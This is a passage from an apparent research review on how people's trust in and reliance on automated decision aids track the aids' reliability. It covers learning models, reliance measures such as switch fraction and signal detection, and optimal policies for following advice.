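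On average, participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability after a change, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it in the time available. The aid's most recent answer had a large effect, with estimates noticeably lower just after an error than just after a success. Participants who had experienced a period of low reliability still gave lower estimates once the aid was performing well again. This happened even though they had the correct answer after every decision, which analysts working on live questions almost never have.

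Hutchinson and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to accept advice when they rated the aid's reliability above their own. Practice can therefore affect the results, because a participant who gets better at classifying ships, and knows it, may accept less advice from an aid that has not changed. Low reliability also made participants' estimates of the aid's reliability diverge from how often they accepted its advice.

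Another experiment found much weaker carry-over. Researchers trained 40 people for three hours on a simulated process-control plant, with a system that was either 100 or 50 per cent reliable. In a later session of two and a half hours, the system was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Low reliability in the later session reduced performance and self-confidence, but reliability in training had no strong effect on performance or complacency. People may reset their expectations when a new session begins, and hours of fresh experience may have outweighed what they learned in training. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because it spread only 40 people over four combinations of training and testing.

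### How estimates change after each answer

The ship data contain an estimate after every decision, so Strickland and colleagues could test how people learn about an aid from one answer to the next. One of the simplest models they tried, the delta rule, assumes that people compare what they expected with what happened and adjust their estimate by a share of the difference:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + *α*(*c*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

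Here *r*ₜ₋₁ is the person's estimate of the aid's reliability before its latest answer, and *r*ₜ is her estimate afterwards. *c*ₜ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. If the estimate is 0.80 and *α* is 0.1, a correct answer raises it by 0.1 × 0.20 to 0.82, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.1 × 0.80 to 0.72. The drop is four times the size of the rise, so the changes cancel out on average if the aid is wrong one time in five.

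The rule's estimate is a weighted average of past results in which recent results count for more. On average, a fraction (1 − *α*)ⁿ of the error caused by a change in the aid's reliability remains after *n* decisions. With a learning rate of 0.03, about 30 per cent remains after 40 decisions. If someone's estimate was 95 per cent when the aid's reliability fell to 55, it would still be about 67 per cent after 40 decisions, which is when the aid in the second ship experiment recovered. A learning rate of 0.35 removes almost 90 per cent of the error in five decisions but makes the estimate unstable. If an aid's errors were independent and its reliability stayed at 75 per cent, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 20 points at a rate of 0.35, compared with 5 points at 0.03.

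A single learning rate did not fit the ship data well, because participants reacted strongly to the latest answer but changed their longer-term view slowly. The model that fitted best runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, she reports the fast one.

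The run below starts both estimates at 90 per cent. It uses learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 30 percentage points, the average values that Strickland and colleagues fitted for the group that began at 95 per cent in the second experiment.

| Aid's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| wrong | 87.3 | 58.5 | 87.3 |
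| right | 87.7 | 73.0 | 87.7 |
| wrong | 85.1 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| wrong | 82.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| right | 83.0 | 55.1 | 83.0 |

One error hardly changes the reported estimate, but two more shortly afterwards make it drop sharply. A single correct answer then brings the estimates close enough together for the person to return to the slow estimate. Real participants' answers were noisier than this, and the model includes a separate term for that random variation.

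Strickland and colleagues compared eight models, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed delta rule came first in seven of the eight groups and second in the other. In that group, which began at 55 per cent in the second experiment, one participant with unusual responses accounted for the exception. The ordinary delta rule also did well. The other candidates were:

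- a Bayesian model in which the aid has one fixed reliability and every past answer counts equally
- a model in which people leave their estimate alone until they have strong evidence that it is wrong, and then change it in one step
- three models in which people base each estimate on a sample of remembered results
- a baseline in which people never learn.

The Bayesian model did badly because it cannot reproduce the strong effect of recent answers. Under that model, someone who began with no view and saw 38 correct answers in the first 40, then 22 in the next 40, would put the aid's reliability at about 74 per cent. That is close to the average over both periods but far too high for an aid that is now correct only 55 per cent of the time. The longer the good record, the more slowly the estimate would fall. An analyst who reasoned this way would be very slow to notice that an adversary had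 tampered with an aid she had used successfully for years.

In these experiments, giving more weight to recent answers did not help predict the next one. Each block had a fixed number of errors, so an error made another slightly less likely on the next decision, yet participants lowered their estimates after errors. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if aids tend to have good and bad spells.

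The winning model describes each group as a whole better than it describes some of its members. For 83 per cent of participants, one model clearly fit best. Among those participants, it was one of the two delta rules for between 26 and 61 per cent, depending on the group. In the third experiment, the share best described by the baseline, which assumes no learning, was 47 per cent after the small drop, 26 per cent after the medium drop and 4 per cent after the large one. Groups averaged about 30 people, so these percentages are rough, but the pattern is plausible. Participants had been told that the aid was 90 per cent reliable, and in the small-drop group it was at that level for all but 40 of the 160 decisions. A modest drop may leave many people's views of the aid unchanged even when they see every error.

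Someone whose estimate of an aid's reliability stays the same after a trial may still be learning. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 participants used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then rated how likely it was to be right in future. On 67.3 per cent of trials, they did not change their rating. When they did, they changed it by close to the amount an ideal Bayesian learner would. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they expected.

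Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers or not bother to report small changes. For example, under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, a correct answer raises an estimate of 90 per cent to only 90.3, a change people are unlikely to report on a slider marked from 0 to 100.

The slider's design can also affect which model appears to fit best. In earlier research on how people estimate probabilities, the slider stayed where the participant had last left it. Leaving it there took no effort, which may have produced the long flat stretches and sudden jumps that favoured the model of stepwise change. Hutchinson and colleagues reset their slider to 50 before every estimate, so participants had to set it each time. This encourages small updates but may also pull estimates towards 50. Strickland and colleagues excluded people who left the slider at 50 more than half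 the time, which may have removed some of those who had learned least.

### When trust does not follow a slope

Ratings of trust have responded less to changes in an aid's reliability than estimates of that reliability have. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, describe an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another, over 300 trials. Participants did not learn whether their answers were correct. Trust fell in both groups, although participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability. More self-confident participants changed their trust more as the aid's reliability changed.

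The aid's performance does not easily explain the decline in the rising group. People may have tired of the task and rated everything lower, and a group with constant reliability could have shown whether this happened. Without the correct answers, they may also have blamed the aid for disagreements caused by their own mistakes.

Holland and colleagues repeated the schedule with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, changing the aid's reliability by 10 percentage points every 50 trials. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with the two colours in a ratio of 51 to 49. They knew that the aid was not always accurate, but they were not told how reliable it was and received no outcome feedback. The researchers recruited 139 people and analysed data from 80, after excluding those whose unaided first answers were barely better than chance.

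This time trust stayed level in both groups. Participants' willingness to switch to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own followed reliability only weakly. It rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the rising group and fell by about 3 in the falling group, so a 50-point change in the aid's reliability changed willingness to switch by only 10 to 15 points. The difference between the two trends was statistically clear, but neither trend was clear by itself.

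A lack of feedback does not seem enough to explain why trust did not follow the aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) ran the same rising and falling schedules with 80 Mechanical Turk workers who learned the correct answer after every trial. Trust stayed higher throughout in the group that had started with a perfect aid. By the last 50 trials, that group's aid was right only half the time, yet they trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that was now perfect. Feedback did matter in four experiments on conversational advisers, where *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they learned the correct answers.

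That result is remarkable if it holds up, but the statistical test appears to treat each person's repeated ratings as independent, which would make the difference between two groups of about 40 people look more certain than it is. The result also conflicts with the ship experiments, where participants with the same kind of feedback revised their views, though slowly.

The researchers' different questions may be part of the explanation. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct, a definite value that participants could learn from the feedback. Holland and Neyedli asked how far participants agreed that they could trust the system. Someone can lower her estimate of an aid from 90 to 80 per cent and still agree that she can trust it, particularly if she finds the task hard. The ship experiments also changed reliability in larger jumps, and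 participants were asked for an estimate after every decision, rather than every ten trials as in the colour task. Asking people often about an aid's accuracy probably makes them pay more attention to it.

### Several aids in one session

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), found that people's trust in an aid approached its accuracy quite quickly. Their 30 participants, 23 university students and seven IT professionals, played quality inspectors in a glass factory. A warning light indicated whether each glass was faulty, and participants chose to pass or examine it. They used seven versions of the aid in random order, for 30 trials each, and were not told the reliabilities, which ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. After every trial, participants saw the true condition of the glass, then rated their trust in the aid and estimated both its accuracy and their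 own.

After five trials, average trust was already higher for more reliable aids, and by about trial 25 it had stopped changing. Trust rose as people used aids that were at least 70 per cent reliable and fell as they used the others. People's estimates of accuracy were close for the three best aids, but more than 10 percentage points off for those at 50 per cent or below. The order of the trust ratings is the firmest part of the trust result, because Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A rescaled rating of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the person thought the aid was right 80 per cent of the time.

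Two features of the task made learning unusually easy. Participants never saw the glass before deciding, so they had only the light to go on and no impression of their own to weigh against it. The researchers also told them that each block used a different aid, which gave them a reason to disregard the previous one. The experiment therefore shows that people can tell good aids from bad ones when they have outcome feedback and know when one aid replaces another, but not that they would adjust as quickly if a familiar aid got worse.

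Their behaviour was also less finely adjusted than their ratings. Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line to how often participants agreed with the light, given how accurate they believed it to be:

agreement = 0.521 + 0.47 × perceived accuracy

According to this line, someone who thought the aid was right 30 per cent of the time would still agree with it on about 66 per cent of trials, and someone who thought it was right 90 per cent of the time would agree on about 94 per cent. With only two possible answers, a person who believes an aid is usually wrong would do best to choose the opposite every time. Participants risked only an imaginary $100 for each mistake, which may have made them more willing to follow a light they distrusted.

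Software updates often leave an aid's name and appearance unchanged, so analysts may not get the clear boundary between versions that these participants had. Researchers could test how much the boundary matters by making the same change to an aid for two groups and telling only one group that the aid is new.

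## Measuring reliance apart from agreement and trust

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person's answers match the aid's. But when a study makes the aid less accurate, matches become rarer even if the person never looks at its advice, so this measure can show a drop in reliance that never happened.

Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions with 70 per cent accuracy and ignores her aid, whose errors are unrelated to hers. She and the aid agree when both are right or both are wrong. If her accuracy is *h* and the aid's is *a*, they agree at a rate of

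*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

Over 100 questions, she would get the following results with a good aid and a poor one.

| | Aid 90% accurate | Aid 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 42 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |
| Total agreements | 66 | 54 |
| Aid right, analyst wrong | 27 | 18 |
| Aid wrong, analyst right | 7 | 28 |
| Total disagreements | 34 | 46 |

Agreement falls by 12 percentage points even though she relied on neither aid, and it would fall further if she were more skilled. Each point of aid accuracy changes agreement by 2*h* − 1 points, so an analyst who is right 95 per cent of the time and ignores the aid would show a drop of 27 points. An analyst who accepts every recommendation always agrees with both aids and shows no drop. Neither analyst responds to the aid's accuracy, but an experimenter who counted matches would conclude that the one who ignores the aid does.

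Agreement rates from real workplaces are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a system that rates prison inmates' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, even though only 18 per cent of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This may well be excessive reliance, but officials see the rating before they confirm or change it, so nobody knows how often they would have reached the same rating alone.

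Analysing correct and incorrect recommendations separately solves part of the problem. The analyst who ignores her aid matches 70 per cent of its correct recommendations and 30 per cent of its incorrect ones, however accurate the aid is. But under the usual definition, she still over-relies on 30 per cent of the incorrect recommendations, even though she made the same mistakes independently. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed scored reliance this way.

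### Counting switches

A better method is to ask for the person's answer before showing the advice, then let her revise it. If her first answer already matches the aid's, her final answer reveals little about reliance. If the two differ, she has to change her mind to follow the aid. The standard measure, given in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), uses only these disagreement trials:

switch fraction = switches to the aid's answer / disagreement trials

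An analyst who ignores the aid now scores zero at every level of accuracy, and one who always accepts its advice scores 100 per cent.

The switch fraction can still change when a person's view of the aid has not, because a more accurate aid is right in a larger share of disagreements. In the table above, the 90 per cent aid is right in 27 of 34 disagreements (79 per cent), and the 60 per cent aid in 18 of 46 (39 per cent). People often have some sense of which of their own answers may be wrong, so they are more likely to switch when the aid is right.

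Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated this difference from ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgments. The 1,229 participants ranged from endoscopists and dermatologists to online workers, and the datasets differed in whether people knew the AI's accuracy or learned the right answers. When the AI disagreed with their own judgment, participants adopted its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong.

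If the analyst in the example switched at those two rates with both aids, her overall switch fraction would be 31 per cent with the good aid and 25 per cent with the poor one. Her reliance would seem to track the aid's reliability, even though she had judged each recommendation on its merits and learned nothing about the aid.

Experimenters can avoid this by calculating two rates:

- relative AI reliance, the share of trials on which she switched, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the aid was right
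- relative self-reliance, the share of trials on which she kept her answer, out of those where her first answer was right and the aid was wrong.

If an analyst has become warier of the aid, her relative AI reliance should fall and her relative self-reliance should rise. If both stay the same while her overall switch fraction falls, the likely cause is a change in the mix of good and bad advice. Researchers need to know the correct answers to calculate the two relative measures, but not the overall switch fraction. Without those answers, they can measure a change in switching but cannot rule out that the mix of advice caused it.

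The split also leaves few trials in each category. Over 40 questions, the analyst would disagree with the 90 per cent aid about 14 times, and the aid would be wrong in about three of those disagreements. One impulsive switch would move her relative self-reliance by about a third. Researchers need long sessions, or enough participants to estimate the rates for a group.

Separate rates also show whether a change in reliance helped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied an AI that combined outputs from different kinds of data. Participants saw these separate outputs, and the AI's accuracy was kept at 75 per cent whether the outputs agreed or conflicted. Participants followed the advice more when the outputs agreed, although it was no more likely to be correct. The display did not help them detect wrong advice.

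### Numerical judgments and drafted text

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, the aid's estimate is 70 per cent and she settles on 40, she has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the aid's estimate, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she kept her estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the aid's. Like the overall switch fraction, the weight can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, so researchers can use it for forecasts and for questions about intentions.

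The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. An analyst who moves from 58 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 2, although she barely changed her estimate. Averages can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.5 could come from an analyst who always moves halfway to the advice or from one who adopts it half the time and ignores it otherwise. If people discount advice that is far from their own estimate, an aid that makes larger errors will receive less weight even from people who have formed no opinion of it.

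Neither measure suits a drafted assessment, because an analyst may keep some parts and reject others. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the user's text with the AI's, for instance by counting the edits between them or scoring how similar their meanings are. But two texts based on the same reporting will resemble each other anyway, so a similarity score can also count agreement as reliance. For an experiment on reliability, it may be easier to ask the analyst for a conclusion and a probability before she sees the draft and again after she has edited it.

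### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Berger and colleagues applied it to advice. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of incorrect opposing advice that they adopt. The function *z* converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, and criterion, *c*, are then

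*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The overall rates of 34 and 20 per cent give a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63. A *d′* of zero would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad, so 0.43 means they could, but poorly. The positive *c* means they tended to reject opposing advice.

For a study of changing reliability, the criterion, *c*, is the more direct measure of reliance. Suppose an aid gets worse and people become warier without getting better at spotting its errors. Their *d′* would stay at 0.43, but their *c* might rise to 0.9 because they are more reluctant to switch. Both adoption rates would then fall, to 25 per cent of correct opposing advice and 13 per cent of incorrect.

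The formulas give no finite value when someone accepts all or none of the correct recommendations, or all or none of the incorrect ones, because *z* is then infinite. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a common correction that replaces a rate of zero with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials of that kind. This can create a false difference between reliability levels. Over 100 trials, a 90 per cent accurate aid makes ten errors and a 60 per cent accurate aid makes 40. Someone who rejects every incorrect recommendation therefore gets a corrected rate of 5 per cent with the first aid and 1.25 per cent with the second. If her hit rate is the same with both, she will appear about 0.6 less sensitive with the better aid and readier to accept its advice. The researcher can avoid this by using the same number of incorrect recommendations for each reliability level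 in the calculation.

Signal detection theory can also measure reliance without a first answer if the experimenter applies it to the task itself. A hit is now a report of a target that is present, and a false alarm is a report of one that is absent. The experimenter calculates the criterion separately for trials on which the aid signals "target" and trials on which it signals "no target". Here are two analysts who are equally good at finding targets.

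| | Aid says "target" | Aid says "no target" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores aid: hits, false alarms | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |
| Ignores aid: criterion | 0 | 0 |
| Uses aid: hits, false alarms | 85%, 50% | 50%, 15% |
| Uses aid: criterion | −0.52 | 0.52 |

Both analysts have a sensitivity of about 1.04 in each column. The second analyst needs less evidence to report a target when the aid has reported one, and the gap between her two criteria measures her reliance. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their criterion in the direction of the aid's answer, but by less than the optimal shift, which depends partly on the aid's accuracy.

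Overall sensitivity with an aid measures the joint performance of person and aid, and is less informative about reliance. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85 and 96 per cent reliable improved people's discrimination, while a 60 per cent reliable aid did not. People might have ignored the 60 per cent aid, or used it and gained little because it was so often wrong.

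### Alarms and silences

Alarm researchers' distinction between compliance and reliance gives two separate rates:

compliance = alarms acted on / all alarms

reliance (narrow sense) = silences with no action / all silences

These two rates have the same weakness as agreement if people can examine the evidence themselves. Suppose an analyst ignores the launcher-detecting aid described earlier, finds 70 per cent of launchers, and wrongly reports a launcher in 30 per cent of empty images. In a crisis region where half the images contain a launcher, 80 per cent of the aid's flags are correct, and she reports a launcher in 62 per cent of flagged images. In a quiet region where 10 per cent of images contain a launcher, only 31 per cent of flags are correct, and she reports a launcher in 42 per cent of flagged images. Her compliance seems to have dropped by 20 points, although she ignored the aid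 in both regions.

Experimenters can solve this by hiding the evidence until participants ask to see it, then counting how often they act on the aid's answer without asking. Holland and colleagues avoid the terms and use "dependence" to mean switching to the aid's answer after giving a different one.

### Whether a first answer changes reliance

Asking people to answer before they see advice probably makes them less likely to follow it, at least when the advice is wrong. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Six of the 12 recommendations matched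 an answer key reviewed by a panel of experts, and the other six contained a deliberate error.

When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high among those who had answered first, and their odds of copying the bad recommendation in full were 60 per cent lower. When the recommendation was correct, the odds of a correct answer were 18 per cent lower in the group that answered first, but the plausible range ran from 40 per cent lower to 13 per cent higher. Answering first may have made people somewhat more resistant to good advice too.

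Agudo and colleagues also found that wrong advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves. In their first experiment, 150 adults in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty in three invented cases, with help from an AI that was wrong about the last one. The participants did not know how accurate the AI was. The finding is weaker evidence about whether people resist bad advice, because those who judged first did so before the advice could affect their judgment.

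Holland and colleagues closely followed an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust fell whether the aid was improving or getting worse, but they had participants give their own answer before seeing the advice on every trial. In this version, trust stayed level. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may have changed how participants saw the advice in relation to their own performance.

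If every participant answers before seeing the aid's advice, the effect of answering first may largely cancel out when researchers compare reliability levels. It will not cancel completely if answering first mainly protects people from bad advice, as Yan's results suggest, because a poor aid gives more bad advice. Answering first would then reduce reliance on the poor aid more than on the good one, and reliance would appear to track reliability better than it does among analysts who see the aid's answer first.

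People also change their minds without any advice. An experimenter can estimate how often this happens by asking some participants to review their first answer and answer again without seeing a recommendation, as Yan's third group did.

Another option is to compare aided with unaided decisions on matching problems. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues did this in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, with 24 psychology students and members of the public. Each participant saw 2,400 pairs of aircraft on a simulated radar display and judged whether the two aircraft would come too close to each other. In half the trials, an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time recommended an answer. Participants knew the aid was imperfect and saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake.

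Participants were right on 94 per cent of trials with correct advice and 89 per cent of comparable trials without advice. Correct advice therefore reduced errors by a little under half, from 11 to 6 per cent. With incorrect advice, accuracy was only 73 per cent. This method does not interfere with the aided decision, but it measures the effect of advice across a set of trials and cannot show which decisions the advice changed.

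Berger and colleagues used a similar calculation for datasets in which different people worked with and without AI. If 40 per cent of the unaided group disagree with the AI about a case and 30 per cent of the aided group do, the advice has removed a quarter of the disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25 per cent. They set the rate to zero if the aided group moved away from the advice or if everyone in the unaided group already agreed with it. This makes estimates for individual cases rough, especially when few people judged the case.

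### Advice as one input or as a trigger

Two people can follow an aid equally often but use it differently. One may study the aircraft and give the advice some weight, while the other responds to the advice almost immediately. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) used response times to distinguish between these two uses. Their participants did a similar air traffic task, either alone or with an aid that was 75 or 95 per cent reliable.

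The researchers fitted an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a threshold first. Advice can add evidence for the answer it recommends (excitation) and can slow the build-up of evidence for the other answer (inhibition).

Suppose the threshold is 100 units and two aircraft are in conflict. Without advice, evidence for "conflict" grows by 25 units a second and evidence for "no conflict" by 20, so the person correctly answers "conflict" after four seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict". If the advice inhibits the correct answer by 10 units a second, the person answers "no conflict" after five seconds. If it excites the wrong answer by 10 units a second, the person answers "no conflict" after 3.3 seconds. The mistake is the same in both cases,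 but excitation makes it faster. The real model also includes random variation in each race.

With inhibition alone, the person still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach the threshold and answer, whereas strong excitation can produce an answer with little of that evidence. Strickland and colleagues found that people mainly treated the 75 per cent aid as an adviser, but used the 95 per cent aid's advice as a direct input to their decisions. The 75 per cent aid also affected answers and response times less, and people trusted it less.

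The aid's accuracy relative to the person's own may explain the change. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes a general pattern in which people mostly use inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and start using excitation when it is more reliable. The earlier experiment with the 90 per cent aid fits this pattern, because participants were also right about 90 per cent of the time without the aid, and the model showed mainly inhibition. But participants in that experiment also faced a penalty nine times as large for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice. They knew the first penalty was much larger, which gave them another reason to check the aircraft themselves.

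An analyst who accepts 80 per cent of an aid's recommendations after weighing the evidence may notice a decline in its quality sooner than one who accepts 80 per cent on sight. A switch fraction would not distinguish the two analysts. The modelling approach needs hundreds of quick decisions from each person, so it would be hard to apply to intelligence assessments that take hours.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

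In the air traffic experiment with two reliability levels, people whose decisions showed more direct influence from the aid also tended to report more trust in it. Trust ratings can therefore provide some information about how people differ in their reliance, but they are a poor substitute for behaviour for testing whether reliance changes with the aid's accuracy.

Holland and colleagues' experiment with rising and falling reliability, described earlier, shows why. The online workers' agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" stayed level in both groups. Their dependence on the aid weakly tracked its reliability, and the accuracy of their final answers tracked it much more clearly.

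A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that the change in reliability made no difference. The ratings measured only opinions of the aid, but an analyst's decision to switch to the aid's answer also depends on how sure she is of her own. She can therefore defer to the aid more on some trials than on others even if her opinion of it stays the same.

This could account for much of the change in dependence. Holland and colleagues counted switches without separating correct from incorrect advice, and the mix changed greatly over the session. If someone is right 70 per cent of the time, an aid with 50 per cent accuracy is right in 30 per cent of their disagreements, and a perfect aid is right in all of them. If she adopted correct and incorrect opposing advice at the average rates that Berger and colleagues found, her switch fraction would be 24 per cent with the first aid and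 34 per cent with the second. This 10-point rise is close to the change of 10 to 15 points in the experiment. Participants may therefore have followed the aid's reliability without noticing that it had changed, which would also explain why their trust stayed level. Separate switch fractions for correct and incorrect advice would help show whether they did.

Trust can also change more than behaviour does. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles, 193 students and members of the public used an aid that was 65 or 90 per cent reliable and received full feedback after every trial. Average trust was 3.14 out of 5 with the better aid and 2.30 with the poorer one, a large difference. The hit rate, the share of good recommendations that people accepted, was 93 per cent with the better aid and 88 per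 cent with the poorer one. Rejection of bad recommendations did not clearly differ. The results were similar or stronger on the 90 trials identical in both conditions, so differences between the missions do not explain them.

The hit rate in this experiment measured both reliance and the ability to judge the aid's information. To score a hit, participants had to choose the recommended vehicle and correctly say whether the aid's information was accurate. Some of the gap between 93 and 88 per cent may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding the poorer aid's mistakes rather than lower reliance.

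The researchers also varied how much of the aid's reasoning participants could see. The hit rate was lower for the poorer aid when the display was less detailed, but about the same for both aids when the display showed how the aid had calculated its scores. The extra detail did not stop people from following some of the better aid's bad recommendations. People who had it rejected 65 per cent of these, compared with 76 per cent of the poorer aid's. That difference is uncertain, partly because each person saw at most 12 bad recommendations from the better aid in 120 trials.

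## What counts as reliance that tracks reliability

Researchers can judge an analyst's reliance by three standards. Suppose that when she and an aid disagree, she would do best to adopt a good aid's answer 90 per cent of the time and a poor aid's answer 40 per cent of the time. Her reliance meets the standard of direction if she follows the good aid more often than the poor one. It meets the standard of amount if the gap between her two rates is 50 percentage points, and the standard of level only if the rates themselves are 90 and 40 per cent.

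| | Follows good aid | Follows poor aid | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 60% | 50% | Direction |
| Analyst B | 80% | 30% | Amount |
| Analyst C | 90% | 40% | Level |

To check direction, an experimenter needs two accuracy levels and a measure of reliance. To check amount or level, she also needs to know the best rates, which depend on how accurate the analyst is without the aid. The amount and level standards correspond roughly to what Lee and See call resolution and calibration, applied to behaviour instead of trust.

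### When to follow the aid

Take again an analyst who is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and whose errors are unrelated to the aid's. She disagrees with an 80 per cent aid on 38 questions in 100, and the aid is right on 24 of those, or 63 per cent. If the aid's accuracy is *a* and hers is *h*, the probability that the aid is right when they disagree is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

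| Aid's reliability | Probability that the aid is right on a disagreement trial | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.89 | Always follow |
| 80% | 0.63 | Always follow |
| 60% | 0.39 | Never follow |

The probability crosses one-half where *a* equals *h*. An analyst who knows nothing more about the individual question should therefore always adopt the aid's answer if the aid is more accurate than she is, and never if it is less accurate.

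This analyst is therefore right to keep following an aid whose reliability falls from 95 to 80 per cent. A colleague with the same skill who responds by following the aid on only 85 per cent of disagreement trials scores 78.5 per cent instead of 80, despite looking more alert to the aid's quality. An experimenter who counts any fall in reliance as a success would wrongly rank the colleague above the analyst.

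A small change in the aid's accuracy can matter more than a large one. This analyst should stop following the aid if its accuracy falls from 72 to 67 per cent, because it is then less accurate than she is. She should keep following it after a fall from 95 to 75 per cent, since it still outperforms her.

The policy holds even when the analyst's and the aid's errors are related. People and aids often fail on the same hard questions, which leaves fewer disagreements. If the analyst and the 80 per cent aid were both wrong on 12 questions in 100 instead of six, the aid would be right on 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. But with two possible answers, the questions only the aid gets right always outnumber those only the analyst gets right by the difference between their accuracies, here ten in 100, so the crossing point does not change.

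### Why matching is not the best policy

It may seem natural to follow an 80 per cent aid about 80 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. It would give an experimenter a pleasing graph, since reliance would rise and fall point for point with reliability, but it costs accuracy. If the analyst follows the aid on a share *m* of disagreement trials, picked at random, her final accuracy is

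*h* + *m*(*a* − *h*)

Increasing *m* always helps the analyst when the aid is better than she is and always hurts when it is worse, so she should raise *m* to 1 when the aid is better.

| Aid's reliability | Accuracy with matching | Accuracy with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 80% | 78% | 80% |
| 60% | 64% | 70% |

Matching reduces accuracy most with the poorest aid, because the analyst still adopts its answer on 60 per cent of disagreements, although she should ignore it. It also reduces accuracy when someone has no evidence except the aid's answer. If an aid gives yes-or-no answers that are right 80 per cent of the time, a person who accepts them four times in five and otherwise chooses the opposite is right only 68 per cent of the time. Schuler notes that researchers still disagree about whether matching is a sophisticated response to uncertainty or a limit on human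 reasoning.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares people's performance with seven models of how they might combine their own judgment with an aid's. One model, "best decides", is the policy worked out above, in which the more accurate party settles every disagreement. Another is matching, and a third, "coin flip", settles disagreements at random, so a person who is 70 per cent accurate with an aid that is 93 per cent accurate ends up at 81.5 per cent.

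Participants judged whether images made of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, alone or with an aid that was 93 per cent reliable. The first of the three experiments used 40 adults, most of them young, recruited from Flinders University in Australia. With the aid, their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart was closest to what the two least efficient models predicted. Performance was similar whether the aid gave only an answer or also indicated how strong its evidence was. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found similar inefficiency with X-ray images of luggage, some containing a knife. The aid was again 93 per cent reliable, and performance was closest to that of someone who defers to it half the time.

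### What makes the best response more gradual

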